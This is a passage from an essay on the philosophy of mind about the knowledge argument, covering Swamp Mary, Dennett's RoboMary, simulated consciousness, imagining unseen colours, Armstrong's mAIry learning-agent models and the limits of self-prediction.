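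Conee's example of Martha, who doesn't know what cherry red is like until she actually imagines it, suggests a different objection: Swamp Mary doesn't know what red is like because she hasn't imagined it either. Mandik (2008), in *Swamp Mary's revenge*, includes not having imagined the experience in his definition of such a knower, whom he calls a "deviant". But Martha still has to construct cherry red from similar shades, whereas Swamp Mary already has the trace of red, as ordinary people do while they look at green grass. If she doesn't know what red is like, then either ordinary people don't know it most of the time, or it matters how the trace got there, and it is hard to see why that would matter except as a question about luck.

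It is unclear how many philosophers have held the experience requirement. Unger cited passages by H. H. Price, Bertrand Russell and Gilbert Ryle, but Alter reports that none of the passages states or implies it. Locke and Hume held principles that seem to suggest it, though they may have meant these only as truths about how human minds happen to work. Swamp Mary doesn't refute a claim of that sort, because lightning doesn't in fact teach people what colours look like, and it may well be true that no human being has learned what red is like without seeing any colours.

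### Locked RoboMary

Swamp Mary did nothing to get her knowledge, so her case doesn't help someone who wants to find out what red is like. In *What RoboMary Knows* (2007), Dennett described a robot that reaches a similar state on purpose, using what it knows about physics. RoboMary has all of Mary's physical knowledge. In the version that Dennett emphasises most, someone has also locked her colour system, so that the registers holding a code for each pixel of her visual field accept only grey-scale values. She uses the same registers for imagining things, so she can't simply picture a tomato in colour. Alter quotes Dennett's account of what she does instead, which goes roughly as follows:

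1. She builds a model of herself from the outside, just as she would model any other being's colour vision, and works out how she would react to every possible colour.
2. She puts a ripe tomato in front of her black-and-white cameras. The cameras give her middling grey values, which lead to thousands of temporary settings in the rest of her machinery. Her total response to the grey tomato is state A.
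3. She finds out what state her model goes into. This is state B, the one she would have gone into herself if her colour system had not been locked.
4. She notes all the differences between A and B, makes the necessary adjustments, and so puts herself into B.

Dennett says that B is the state that a color experience normally causes in a robot exactly like RoboMary, not an "illicit state of color experience". He concludes that she now knows just what it is like for her to see a red tomato. There seems to be no reason in principle why Mary couldn't do the same in her room, and Dennett thinks that recognising this should make us less confident that she would learn anything on leaving.

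Mary would need tools that no human has, because people can't reset their own neurons at will. But the thought experiment is about what complete physical knowledge would make possible, so Dennett can assume she has those tools.

Alter accepts that RoboMary ends up knowing what red is like. But she does so by putting herself into a state that amounts to having the knowledge, which he thinks is little better than unlocking her colour system. This is no more a deduction than using the device in his geometry example, so her success doesn't count against the non-deducibility claim.

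He thinks any variation on the case will face a dilemma. If B involves colour phenomenology, RoboMary cheats. He grants that there may be nothing it is like to be in B, but B could still contain the information about how red looks, as an ordinary person's memory does, and Mary should be just as puzzled about what information B contains as she is about red itself. If B involves no colour phenomenology, it is hard to see how being in B would let anyone deduce how red looks.

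RoboMary certainly deduces from physics alone which state B is, down to the last setting. She also has good reason to trust the result, since she knows that seeing a tomato would have caused B, so she isn't merely lucky like Swamp Mary. But she doesn't seem to deduce how red looks. Even with a complete description of B, she can't say what someone in B knows about red before the adjustment. She can say it afterwards only because she is in B herself.

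Dennett would probably reject the assumption that B contains any information that a description of it leaves out. If B is just a large set of dispositions to react, Mary can learn everything about it from her books. But then it is unclear why RoboMary has to adjust herself. If a complete description of B is enough for knowing what red is like, she should have known this as soon as her model reached B. If she gains something by adjusting herself, the description wasn't enough. A physicalist can still say, as Lewis does, that she gains an ability, but then the example supports the ability hypothesis and not the claim that Mary already knows what red is like.

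Dennett himself answers that the line between deduction and other ways of using one's knowledge is artificial. He seems to support this with another character, Rosemary, Mary's daughter, who has seen colours all her life and knows as much physics as her mother. Rosemary finds it hard to imagine not knowing what red is like, because she knows too much. Dennett regards this as a psychological obstacle, not a gap in her knowledge. Perhaps he means that RoboMary's lock is also just an obstacle to her imagination and needn't limit what she can find out by reasoning. Alter replies that he never claimed the lock interfered with her reasoning, only that she reached her knowledge by something more than reasoning from physical information.

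Dennett can fairly say that the distinction doesn't matter for some purposes. Someone who only wanted to know what red is like would be happy to learn it by adjusting her brain. But he offers the case as a reason to doubt that Mary learns anything on her release, and in the knowledge argument she has no tools for adjusting her brain. The argument is about whether she already knows how red looks from the facts in her books. Its defenders can agree that she might use those facts to build a machine that would give her the knowledge, just as she might use them to build a colour television.

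Beaton (2005), in *What RoboDennett still doesn't know*, responds to an earlier version of Dennett's paper and also thinks Dennett's reasoning is flawed. He thinks the flaw concerns the core of functionalism, the view that mental states are functional states, and isn't a simple equivocation on "knows". He also thinks it depends on whether Dennett is right that there is "no fact of the matter" about what subjective experience consists in. Alter says Beaton's objection is related to his own but, unlike his own, assumes a version of the ability hypothesis.

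The claim that there is no fact of the matter also seems to be a problem for Dennett's description of B. To avoid the charge of cheating, he has to separate the experience of red, which RoboMary is not allowed to have, from its effects, which she is allowed to give herself. B includes the rest of her machinery's response to a tomato in full colour, including whatever she would then think or say about it. If there is no fact about which of these events belong to the experience and which are only its effects, it is hard to see how Dennett can say that B is just an effect.

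### Studying Swamp Mary from inside the room

Neither Swamp Mary nor RoboMary deduces how red looks. But perhaps Mary could deduce it by studying one of them. Alter constructs an argument of this kind on his opponents' behalf. He calls it the indirect argument, and it goes roughly like this:

1. The phenomenal information in Swamp Mary's brain is equivalent to the information Mary would have if she saw a rose and then returned to her room.
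2. If one can deduce the information Mary would have after returning to her room from physical information, then one can also deduce the information she has while she is looking at the rose.
3. One can deduce the phenomenal information in Swamp Mary's brain from physical information.
4. So one can deduce the information Mary has while she is looking at the rose.

If this argument is sound, the non-deducibility claim is false. The argument also avoids the objection to RoboMary, because here Mary makes the deduction without having to change her own brain. Alter grants the first two steps and rejects the third.

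The third step looks most plausible if Swamp Mary suffers the same temporary brain injury as the man in Alter's earlier example, so that she can't use her knowledge until she recovers. Until then, her knowledge is only a stored state that has never played any part in an experience and that nothing can trigger, and there is nothing it is like to be in it. William Robinson suggested that information about experience resists physical explanation because no description of structure can express it. People may well believe this when they look at something red, but it seems less convincing for an inert arrangement of neurons. The lightning only rearranged her brain, and it's hard to see how that could have added anything but structure.

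Alter asks us to imagine Mary watching the injured Swamp Mary on her black-and-white television. Mary has every physical fact about Swamp Mary and wonders what Swamp Mary knows. He thinks Mary can't rule out that Swamp Mary has stored knowledge of what people call "green" rather than what they call "red", just as she can't work out how red looks by studying people who can see it.

Mary knows that Swamp Mary's brain is in the state that red roses cause, and she can predict that Swamp Mary will say "red" when someone shows her a tomato. But if Alter is right, Mary can't tell which of the qualities she has never encountered is the one Swamp Mary knows.

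Alter thinks the argument for the third step contains two mistakes. The first is the assumption that a brain structure can't carry information that physics can't explain. Even most dualists accept that laws of nature connect the brain with experience, so they can accept that rearranging a brain might give it such information. The second is the assumption that if knowledge exists only as a disposition, one can deduce it from physical facts. Alter points out that his own knowledge of red is only a disposition whenever he isn't seeing or imagining anything red, and it seems no easier to deduce then than when he was looking at a tomato.

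This reply works as a defence because it shows that Swamp Mary's knowledge is no easier to deduce than anyone else's. But it gives no new reason to believe that such knowledge can't be deduced. Someone who already thinks Mary can work out how red looks will also think she can work out what Swamp Mary knows.

One might also doubt that Swamp Mary differs from Mary in the way Alter needs. Mary supposedly lacks a phenomenal concept of red because she has never experienced it, and neither has Swamp Mary. Alter answers with Chalmers's distinction between direct and standing concepts. Swamp Mary has no direct concept of red, but her disposition to recognise the colour gives her a standing concept. The injured Swamp Mary temporarily can't recognise anything red, but she may still have the disposition. Alter compares her to Mark Johnston's example of a glass cup that remains fragile even when it is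 packed so well that it wouldn't break if dropped.

But the injured Swamp Mary may not have phenomenal knowledge at all. Lewis and Nemirow could reply that the injured man keeps only a "proto-ability", a state that normally underlies the abilities but carries no special information. Alter once rejected a similar reply but now thinks this one is probably adequate. If it is, the injured Swamp Mary may also have only a proto-ability. Mary might be able to find out everything about it, but that wouldn't obviously tell her how red looks.

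### Mandik's defence

Mandik had earlier used chimerical colours, which no ordinary surface can have, to argue that we can't tell by intuition that Mary couldn't know what red is like before seeing it. Alter replied that the knowledge argument needs only the claim that she can't deduce what red is like, which leaves open whether she could come to know it in some other way without seeing red.

In *Swamp Mary's revenge*, Mandik says this leaves something unexplained. If Mary learns something when she first sees red, there should be a reason she couldn't have known it before. He thinks the only plausible reason is that knowing what red is like requires having experienced it. He argues that Swamp Mary is a counterexample to this requirement, so nothing explains why Mary would learn anything, and we should stop believing that she does. One could amend the requirement so that a person must either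 have experienced red or be a deviant, but Mandik thinks this explains nothing, because the question was why Mary isn't a deviant.

Some philosophers explain Mary's ignorance in roughly this way. According to *Acquaintance, Parsimony, and Epiphenomenalism*, she learns something because phenomenal knowledge requires direct acquaintance with phenomenal properties, which is also why one can't deduce phenomenal facts from physical ones. If acquaintance with red requires having experienced it, Swamp Mary is a counterexample to this explanation. Another possible explanation is that Mary can't deduce how red looks because her books describe only structure, and the look of red is not purely a matter of structure. Stoljar and others dispute this second explanation, but it doesn't require her to acquire the knowledge in any particular way, so Swamp Mary doesn't count against it.

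Mandik has another argument, which begins by asking what makes Swamp Mary's brain state a representation of how red looks in the first place. Nobody can know something that they can't represent. He divides theories of representation into four kinds and asks which of them would let an opponent of physicalism say that Swamp Mary knows what red is like:

- The thought might contain the experience it represents, or a copy of it, but Swamp Mary has never had an experience of red for her thought to contain.
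- An experience of red might be among the causes of the thought, but no such experience is part of Swamp Mary's history.
- The thought might have a structure that matches the structure of what it represents. Mandik's opponents can't say this, because they hold that the look of red is simple and has no structure to match.
- There might be laws about what would cause the thought. On Jerry Fodor's theory, for example, a thought can be about cows even if this one wasn't caused by a cow.

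Mandik directs the argument at people who hold that qualia are simple, that they have no physical effects, and that the knowledge argument is sound. If qualia have no effects, they can't cause thoughts, so Fodor's theory doesn't apply to them as it stands. Mandik suggests that his opponents could repair this by saying that a quale "kauses" a thought when the brain state it depends on causes the thought. But he then argues that nobody could know the laws connecting brain states with qualia. Suppose someone finds that a certain brain state in her goes with a vivid red. However often she measures herself, she can't tell whether the same state goes with a slightly faded red in most other people, which would make her own experiences exceptions to the law.

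Mandik's opponents can reply that these laws need only be true, not known. He then argues that Mary can use the same laws. Scientists can think about radio waves, which they can't perceive, because they can read instruments that respond to them, even though they often couldn't check the calibration themselves. If Swamp Mary's brain state represents the look of red because of some law, then Mary, who knows every physical fact about that state, can use Swamp Mary as an instrument. Mary's own thoughts would then represent the look of red too.

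Perhaps they would, but this doesn't seem to be enough. Mary could already think about the look of red as the quality that tomatoes cause in people. If someone shows her Marianna's four coloured slides and doesn't let her scan her own brain or measure the light, she has to guess which is red, whereas Swamp Mary can tell at once. So Swamp Mary has something that Mary can't get by using her as an instrument, even if both think about the same quality.

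However, the slides don't show that this something is information. A physicalist can say that Swamp Mary differs from Mary only in being able to recognise red. Mandik's challenge is still a good one for people who think there is more to the difference, because they have to say what makes Swamp Mary's state knowledge of red rather than of some other colour. The obvious answer is her disposition to recognise red, but it seems Mary could learn from her books that Swamp Mary has this disposition.

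### Swamp Mary under anaesthetic

Mandik also tries to prove directly that the non-deducibility claim is false. Let D be a complete physical description of Swamp Mary, and let Q be the truth about what it is like to see red. He reasons as follows:

1. If D is true, then someone knows that Q.
2. If someone knows that Q, then Q is true.
3. So if D is true, Q is true.
4. So one can deduce a truth about phenomenal character from physical truths.

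The second step holds because nobody can know something false, and the third follows from the first two. Chalmers objected to the first step. He argued that even if Swamp Mary has never experienced red, she has other experiences, and a purely physical description leaves them out. A zombie could fit the same description, and zombies have no phenomenal knowledge.

Mandik's answer is to put Swamp Mary under a general anaesthetic. She now has no experiences, so the physical description shouldn't leave anything out. But anaesthetics don't generally cause amnesia. Mandik has had several operations himself, and they never made him forget his home address or what it is like to see red. Swamp Mary should likewise keep her knowledge while unconscious, so a purely physical description of her seems to describe someone who knows that Q.

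A dualist can answer this ingenious reply. What someone knows while unconscious may depend partly on what she would experience if she woke up. Chalmers suggests that standing concepts get their content partly from dispositions to have conscious states. An anaesthetised zombie could be physically identical to the anaesthetised Swamp Mary but lack these dispositions, because it would have no experiences on waking. If so, the physical description doesn't guarantee the knowledge, even when the person described has no experiences that it could leave out.

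The last step is also weaker than it looks. Mandik first reads "if" in the weakest way, on which a conditional is false only when its first part is true and its second part false. On that reading, "if D, then Q" is true because Q is true, and so is "if Paris is in France, then Q", but nobody could deduce how red looks from the location of Paris. To refute the non-deducibility claim, Mandik must show that Mary can get from D to Q by reasoning alone. Deducing that Swamp Mary knows what red is like isn't enough, because one can know that a friend knows the combination of a safe without being able to open the safe. Mandik also considers the stronger reading and defends it by comparing Swamp Mary to a scientific instrument, so the proof depends on that comparison.

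Swamp Mary may cause more difficulty for physicalists who agree that Mary can't deduce how red looks. Mandik calls them "gappy" physicalists, and *Swamp Thing About Mary*, which describes a talk he gave, reports that he has a separate project of using Swamp Mary against them. Many of them explain Mary's ignorance by saying that thoughts about red contain an experience of red or come from one. On Balog's account, for instance, standing thoughts about pain depend on thoughts that contained a pain. If Swamp Mary knows what red is like, such an account is at best incomplete, because her thoughts have no such source. These physicalists could deny that she knows, but she is physically just like someone who does. Or they could say that her brain contains a template of red, as the pattern-recognising part of Lewis's machine might, and that reading would not produce one in Mary's. This would explain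 why Swamp Mary knows what red is like and Mary doesn't, without requiring anyone to have seen red.

These cases seem to refute the experience requirement, at least as a claim about what is possible. They count against it whether or not physicalism is true, since a dualist can agree that lightning or surgery might leave someone with the knowledge. They don't show that anyone can deduce the character of an experience from the physical facts. Mary could use her physical knowledge to identify which brain state to aim for and to recognise that she had reached it. If she put herself into that state, she would know what red is like without having seen it, though she would not have worked it out from her books.

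## Simulating the experience, in another system or in oneself

Before RoboMary adjusted herself, she ran a model of herself seeing red. Whether a perfect simulation of this kind leaves anything out depends on where it runs and who is supposed to learn from it.

### Three things Mary could run

Suppose Mary uses a computer to calculate, neuron by neuron, what happens in Joe's brain while he looks at a tomato. From the results on her black-and-white screen, she infers which of his neurons fire, how often they fire, and that he is about to say "red". All of this already followed from P, and the computer only did the calculation for her. If she can't learn how red looks from her books, she can't learn it from these results either.

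Some philosophers, however, think that a program with the right organisation would have Joe's experiences. If they are right, the simulated Joe knows what red is like because he sees it, not because he inferred it. Mary can ask him about it, but she could have calculated his answer in advance.

Mary might instead run the process in her own visual system. The program gives her the pattern of activity that a tomato would cause in her visual cortex, and she produces that pattern with electrodes, or perhaps by imagining. If she then experiences red, she knows what red is like from having the experience. She inferred only which pattern to produce and that people have this experience when they look at tomatoes.

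More drastically, Mary might overwrite her brain, replacing herself with the simulated subject. Whether she then learns anything depends on how much of her survives. If the subject is Mary as she would be after seeing a tomato, with all her memories, it is natural to say that Mary now knows what red is like. If the subject is Joe, the result is a second Joe, and nobody is left who remembers wondering how red looks. A bat would be no better, since it couldn't compare its sonar with anything Mary knew. Nagel remarked that even if he could gradually turn into a bat, nothing in his present constitution would let him imagine what that would be like. Like RoboMary, Mary uses inference only to choose what to become.

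### The simulated hurricane

Dennett (1978) gave a well-known example of the difference between simulating something and instantiating it. Meteorologists might produce a good simulation of a hurricane, but nobody would expect it to make them wet or wind-blown. Dennett was considering how one might prove a sceptic wrong about pain by writing a pain program. He thought philosophers often misunderstood the purpose of computer simulation, which doesn't require a simulation to be indistinguishable from what it simulates.

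The meteorologists seem able to learn everything about the hurricane's winds and rainfall without making a real one in the laboratory. They might miss only what it feels like to stand in it, which is a fact about experience. So the example explains why running a program needn't give Mary an experience of red, but not why she should need the experience to know how red looks.

In *The Abstraction Fallacy* (March 2026), Lerchner argues that AI can simulate consciousness but not instantiate it. He holds that computation is a way of describing a physical process, not part of the process. The voltages in a circuit vary continuously, and in his view they count as a finite set of meaningful states only because someone who already has experiences has divided them up that way. Bishop and Nasuto (2026), in *From Maps to Metabolism*, defend a similar view and trace it to earlier writers, including John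 Searle, who remarked in 1980 that a simulated rainstorm won't leave anyone drenched. Bishop and Nasuto report that Lerchner doesn't restrict consciousness to living things and thinks a machine might be conscious if it had the right physical dynamics, but not just because it ran the right program.

The hurricane example can't settle this, because some things do survive being simulated. A simulated calculator really calculates, as Chandaria, Muñoz Morán and colleagues (2026) point out in *From cacophony to hierarchy*. Whether seeing red is more like adding or more like raining depends on the level of description at which consciousness is found, and they think the argument from simulation assumes an answer to that question. *Intrinsic Computational Functionalism and Simulated Consciousness* (2026) grants that neither a film of a brain nor a lookup table whose labels an observer has assigned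 is conscious. But a computer is also a physical object with causes and effects inside it. If these are organised as they are in a conscious brain, then on this view the difference in material is no reason to deny that the computer is conscious. The dispute is really about whether the computational organisation exists before somebody interprets the circuit, and Lerchner would reply that it doesn't.

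Running the simulation doesn't make Mary herself see red, whether Lerchner or his critics are right. His critics' view allows that someone in her computer might see red, which Lerchner denies.

### Imagining red in a colourless room

People can already simulate something like an experience in themselves by imagining it. Amy Kind argues in *Mary's Powers of Imagination* (2019) that Mary can imagine red even before her release, though most philosophers assume she can't. Kind argues that they have confused imagining something with imagining it correctly.

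Children imagine flying over the playground, and adults imagine winning an Oscar or travelling through a wormhole. When people read about a disaster and say "I can't imagine what they're going through", they often mean that it is too awful or that they would rather not try. They may also mean that they would get it wrong, but Kind replies that someone who gets a thing wrong has still imagined it. Memory is different in this respect. A person who was disappointed by some news can't remember having been relieved by it, but a pregnant woman who imagines her baby with less hair than he turns out to have is still imagining her baby.

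Kind argues that what a person imagines depends on what she means to imagine, so if Mary sets out to imagine seeing red, she does imagine it, however badly. One might object that Mary only pictures a shade of grey and calls it red. Kind replies that being wrong about what something is like doesn't change what one was imagining. The mother, for example, doesn't conclude that she had been imagining some other baby for nine months. Kind agrees that this kind of imagining won't teach Mary what red is like.

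Kind doubts that anyone can usefully spell out the natural suggestion that Mary lacks the ability to imagine red *correctly*. D. H. Mellor suggested that imagining an experience correctly means imagining it in a way that lets one recognise it when one has it. Someone who imagines that sugar tastes like salt would fail this test. But some people who went blind late in life say they can still imagine red, though they can no longer recognise it by sight. Bence Nanay therefore required only that a person can distinguish imagining or having the experience from imagining or having any other. Kind objects that on this account Mary might produce exactly the same images before and after her release, and only become better at telling them apart. A drawing can be an accurate likeness of someone without enabling anyone to pick that person out from everyone else.

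Kind suggests that experiences lie at different distances from what a person has already experienced. A trained musician can read an unfamiliar score and imagine how it will sound, and a chef can do something similar with a recipe. Both use familiar experiences as a scaffold for imagining new ones. Kind's more ambitious examples are Mark Haddon, who isn't autistic but wrote a novel with a narrator who appears to be, and the animal scientist Temple Grandin, who says she can place herself inside a cow's body and imagine what it sees and hears. If both imagine correctly, people can correctly imagine experiences quite far from their own. This creates a dilemma for those who hold that knowing what an experience is like is partly an ability to imagine it. If they set the standard for correct imagining high enough to exclude Mary, they may also exclude Haddon and Grandin, but if they lower it, they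 may have to include her.

Haddon and Grandin may know what another creature's experience is like, but a convincing novel or successful prediction doesn't establish that they do. Facilities that use Grandin's equipment report calmer, more cooperative cattle. This is good evidence that she can predict what will frighten a cow, but Feigl's Martian could have designed the same equipment. The praise for Haddon that Kind quotes comes from reviewers and another novelist, so we can't tell from it whether autistic readers thought he had got the experience right.

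Donnchadh O'Conaill (2020), reviewing the volume in which Kind's paper appeared, thinks Peter Kung's distinction between two kinds of imagined content might answer her. An imagined scene can have qualitative content, such as how things look or feel in it, and assigned content, which the imaginer stipulates. When readers imagine Mary in her room, for example, they stipulate that she knows all of colour science, without picturing any of it. Mary can likewise imagine herself in front of a ripe apple and stipulate that she is experiencing red. But she can't picture how red looks, because nothing she has experienced gives her the materials for it. O'Conaill thinks Haddon and Grandin are different, because their experiences probably overlap more with those they are trying to imagine.

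This seems a better way to draw the line than a standard of correctness. It also shows which kind of simulation each sort of imagining is. When Mary only assigns content, she does in her head what the computer did on her desk, and she learns no more than she did from the computer. Someone who supplies the qualitative content uses her own sensory machinery and is in a state at least somewhat like the experience itself.

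O'Conaill's reply doesn't show that Mary could never supply the content. Kind quotes a passage in which Dennett describes Mary daydreaming for hours until she happens to imagine the look of red. She then confirms that she has succeeded by checking the result against everything she knows. Nothing in the story seems impossible. But Mary produces the experience by luck and uses inference only to identify it, so the story doesn't show that she could infer how red looks before she imagined it.

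### Artificial Marys

Stuart Armstrong, who writes on AI safety, has tried to explain Mary's situation by modeling it with simple artificial agents. In his earliest version, from 2016, the agent is a reinforcement learner, a program that learns to act to increase a numerical reward, but it is currently receiving no reward. It can have complete information about itself and about other learners, including identical ones. It can also observe them receiving their rewards, and might even be able to increase those rewards. But none of this information gives it any reward of its own.

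Armstrong's general point is that knowing all about a state doesn't put one into it. An agent can know all about the mental state that seeing red brings about, and know that seeing red brings it about, without being in that state, much as one can know all about measles without having it. This sounds wrong if one confuses knowing all about the state with knowing *that* it has occurred, which nobody can know unless it has.

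In *mAIry's room* (2019), Armstrong describes two learners that each see their own reward and the other's. The other's reward is useful to each learner only as information. Each would give up all knowledge of the other's reward for a tiny increase in its own, and wouldn't give up its own reward to learn how it could have earned the most. Armstrong doesn't call these rewards qualia, but he thinks they have something in common with pleasure and pain, which people also don't treat as mere information.

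The difference is easier to see in temporal-difference learning, a method that adjusts estimates of how good situations are whenever a reward differs from what was expected. Suppose a learner's own reward is 4 units higher than expected. If it adjusts its estimate for the latest situation by a tenth of the error, that estimate rises by 0.4. If the adjustment halves with each step back in time, the estimate for the situation before rises by 0.2, the one before that by 0.1, and so on. When the *other* learner's reward is 4 units higher than expected, the first learner makes none of these adjustments. It is just in a slightly different situation from the expected one, which matters only if the difference helps predict its own future rewards.

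Armstrong's closest analogue of Mary is mAIry, a neural network that has never received a purple input. It knows how networks like itself process colour, and can identify the node whose activation above a certain threshold counts as having seen purple. It can also predict which inputs would activate that node and which of its weights (the adjustable strengths of its connections) would then change. If mAIry can modify itself, it can activate the node and make those changes in advance, and nothing remarkable will happen when it sees a purple flower. If it can't, the flower will activate the node for the first time and changes will spread through the network. mAIry will have predicted these changes, but it couldn't trigger them beforehand and can't stop them once it sees the flower. Armstrong thinks this is what Mary's "wow" amounts to. He concludes that her reaction is no evidence against physicalism,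 unless we also deny that mAIry is physical.

The pseudonymous writer orthonormal had tried a similar strategy in 2011, in *Seeing Red*, the first of three linked posts. Orthonormal asks what causes people to expect Mary to exclaim, rather than whether she learns a fact, and looks for a simpler mind that would react the same way without being programmed with that particular reaction. This model, Martha (unrelated to Conee's Martha), can learn and has a small conscious part, but most of her processing happens outside it. Orthonormal reasons that if the Mary argument were valid, it would also show that Martha isn't wholly physical, although she is by design.

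The division into conscious and unconscious parts is meant to explain why experiences seem impossible to put into words. Perhaps an unconscious part of the mind has detailed information about red that the part controlling speech can't access. In support of this, orthonormal points out that we have this sense of ineffability only about things we are conscious of but process mostly unconsciously. If Mary had never counted past 100 and one day counted 113 sheep, nobody would expect her to say "so that's what 113 looks like!" She might say something similar about the taste of her first pineapple, but not about its progress through her small intestine.

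This observation fits McDermott's account of terms whose inner workings we can't inspect. But those who think that structural descriptions leave out how red looks can explain the sheep example just as well. A number is all structure, so on their view a description of 113 need not leave anything out.

### A change of state or a character

A reader of *Seeing Red* raised what is probably the main difficulty for all these models, which is to explain why someone would have to be in a state to understand it fully only when that state is an experience. Everyone agrees that describing a brain state doesn't put anyone into it. But reading about photosynthesis doesn't make a person photosynthesise either, and nobody thinks a scientist who has never photosynthesised is missing any knowledge of it. Even with a heart attack, a healthy cardiologist seems to lack only the knowledge of what it feels like.

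Armstrong's models don't resolve this. They show that an agent can predict a change in itself perfectly and still undergo something new when the change happens. But mAIry doesn't seem to learn anything from its new state, since the node activated and the weights changed just as it had predicted. Mary, by contrast, seems to learn how tomatoes had looked to other people all along. If seeing purple gives mAIry no such knowledge of other networks, the analogy fails at the point that matters for Jackson's argument. If it does, the argument applies to mAIry too, and a dualist can accept the result. Chalmers, for instance, thinks that experiences have non-physical properties and that a machine with the right organisation would have experiences.

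Armstrong could reply that Mary's impression of having learned something about other people is just an effect of the changes in her brain. That may be true, but he would still need to argue that the impression is mistaken, or that her books already contained what she learned under another description. Philosophers have been debating that without relying on mAIry. The models do support the more modest conclusion that an exclamation of surprise, even from someone who could predict every physical detail, isn't by itself evidence of a non-physical fact.

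Another reader suggested that the puzzle comes from a limitation of human brains. If members of some species could communicate directly in the patterns their neurons use, one who knew what red looked like could pass that knowledge on, and none of them would find Mary's story interesting. This may well be right, but such a message would work by putting the listener's brain into the same state, which is what RoboMary did to herself.

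### Predicting oneself

mAIry is supposed to be able to predict its own changes perfectly. There are reasons to doubt that any agent could do this in complete detail, and they have nothing to do with colour. Donald MacKay, a British physicist who turned to the study of the brain, gave one in *On the Logical Indeterminacy of a Free Choice* (1960).

Suppose a scientist has a complete and accurate description of Joe's brain, and shows it to him. MacKay assumed that any change in what a person believes involves some change in his brain. So if Joe comes to believe the description, it is no longer quite accurate, because it describes his brain before he had that belief. The scientist might allow for this by writing a description that will be accurate if Joe believes it. But that description will be inaccurate if he doesn't, so Joe would be right to believe it, but he wouldn't be mistaken if he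 didn't.

MacKay concluded that there is no complete description of Joe's brain that Joe ought to believe regardless of what he thinks. This holds even if Joe's brain is as mechanical as a clock and a scientist could predict everything he will do, as long as the scientist doesn't tell him. MacKay thought this conclusion was important for free will. That claim is more controversial, because a prediction of Joe's actions might seem to threaten his free will even if it is kept secret from him.

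In *The Impossibility of Accurate State Self-Measurements* (1995), Thomas Breuer proved a related theorem about measurement from inside a system. It shows that an observer can't distinguish all the present states of a system that contains it. The idea of the proof is fairly simple:

1. The observer is only part of the system, so the rest can vary while the observer stays the same. There are therefore two states of the whole system, S1 and S2, in which the observer is in the same state, A.
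2. To identify S1 exactly, the observer must be in some state that indicates S1 and nothing else.
3. Whenever the system is in S1, the observer is in A. So only A could do this job.
4. For the same reason, only A could indicate S2 and nothing else.
5. A can't do both, so the observer can't tell S1 and S2 apart.

The proof holds even if the observer has infinitely many states, so the limit isn't due to a lack of memory. It also holds in classical and quantum physics, whether or not the system is deterministic. But the theorem concerns exact knowledge of every state of the whole system. It doesn't rule out mAIry knowing whether one particular node is active, or an outside observer measuring the first observer and everything else.

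MacKay's corrected description, the one that becomes accurate if Joe believes it, raises the question of when such a self-consistent prediction exists. Imagine a woman predicting how anxious she will be before an exam, on a scale from 0 to 1. If she expects to be very anxious, she prepares more and ends up calmer. Suppose that predicting an anxiety of p produces an actual anxiety of

0.8 − 0.5p.

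If she predicts 0.8, her anxiety will be 0.4. If she then predicts 0.4, it will be 0.6. Predicting 0.6 produces 0.5, and predicting 0.5 produces 0.55. Each revision halves her error and brings her closer to the one prediction that comes true when she makes it. She can find it directly by setting her prediction, p, equal to the anxiety it produces, 0.8 − 0.5p. This gives 1.5p = 0.8, so p is about 0.53.

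Revising a prediction step by step doesn't always work. If predicting an anxiety of p produced an anxiety of 1 − p, the self-consistent prediction would be 0.5, but someone who started from 0.8 would alternate between 0.2 and 0.8 forever. She would have to solve p = 1 − p instead.

On a scale like this, a self-consistent prediction always exists if the actual anxiety depends continuously on the prediction. A prediction of 0 can't be too high and a prediction of 1 can't be too low, so some prediction from 0 to 1 must be exactly right. If the actual anxiety jumps suddenly as the prediction changes, there may be no self-consistent prediction. For example, every prediction would be false if predicting below 0.5 made her so careless that her anxiety reached 1, while any other prediction made her prepare so well that it fell to 0.

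An agent that always does the opposite of what it predicts is in the same position. If it predicts that it will choose tea, it chooses coffee, and vice versa. It can't correctly predict its own choice, however much it knows about itself. Someone else who knows how the agent works and which prediction it is about to make can put the right answer in a sealed envelope.

mAIry's prediction about purple raises no such problem, because Armstrong assumes that thinking about the node doesn't activate it. Nor do these limits explain why Mary doesn't know how red looks. She wants to know how tomatoes look to Joe, and his brain doesn't change when she reads about it. The limits also apply to choosing between tea and coffee, where nobody thinks that there is a special kind of fact to discover. And even when a self-consistent prediction exists, it doesn't supply the character of the experience. People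 make plenty of ordinary mistakes in forecasting their own feelings, but suppose the woman before her exam predicts 0.53 and is exactly right. She knows what that will be like only because she has been anxious before.

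## Predicting how experiences resemble and differ

David Hume imagined a man who has seen every shade of blue except one. Looking at the other shades arranged from darkest to lightest, the man notices that two neighbours differ more than the rest do. Hume thought he could supply the missing shade from his imagination. This conflicted with Hume's view that all simple ideas are copies of earlier impressions, but he considered the case too unusual to give up that view.

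Alter points out that the man could get from the neighbouring shades to the missing one in different ways, only one of which is a deduction. He might look at the gap until the shade comes to him, in which case the neighbouring shades only prompt his imagination. To deduce it, he has to combine what he knows about how the other shades look, without using any further information about what experiences are like. For instance, he might reason that the missing shade is a little lighter than *this* one and a little darker than *that* one, by the same amount. It isn't obvious that this is enough, since Conee's Martha had the same sort of information about cherry red and didn't seem to know what it was like until she imagined it.

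Even if the man deduces the shade, his case is not a counterexample to the non-deducibility claim, because his premises are already about experience. He can think of the neighbouring shades as "this" and "that" only because he has seen them. His case does show that Broad's contrast between motion and colour was too simple, since someone who has seen a few blues can describe an unseen one in much the same way as an unseen motion. Mary can't describe red this way using the greys she has seen, because they differ only in lightness, and no change in lightness turns grey into red.

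### A map made from judgements of likeness

Psychologists can extend Hume's row of blues to all the colours by asking people how different various pairs look. Suppose people rate black and mid-grey as 1 apart, mid-grey and white as 1 apart, and black and white as 2 apart. Three points on a line represent these ratings exactly. If people rate red, green and blue as all 2 apart from one another, the points must form an equilateral triangle instead. With more colours, researchers use a computer to find the arrangement of points whose distances best fit the ratings. The result is a similarity space, in which nearby points stand for experiences that people find alike.

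Albert Munsell built a solid of this kind for colours over a century ago. It is roughly a spindle, with white at the top, black at the bottom, the greys along the axis between them, and the most saturated hues in a ring around the middle. The ring tilts because the strongest yellow is much lighter than the strongest blue. Munsell meant the solid to represent the colours of objects, but philosophers and psychologists also use it for colour sensations. The solid is only approximate, and an accurate one may need a fourth dimension.

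Mary could memorise every distance in this solid. But the distances come from people who have seen the colours, so she would be learning about experience from their reports, not deducing it from physics. The opponent-process model of colour vision instead derives the shape of the solid from the wiring of the visual system. Leo Hurvich and Dorothea Jameson developed the modern version in the 1950s from ideas of the nineteenth-century physiologist Ewald Hering.

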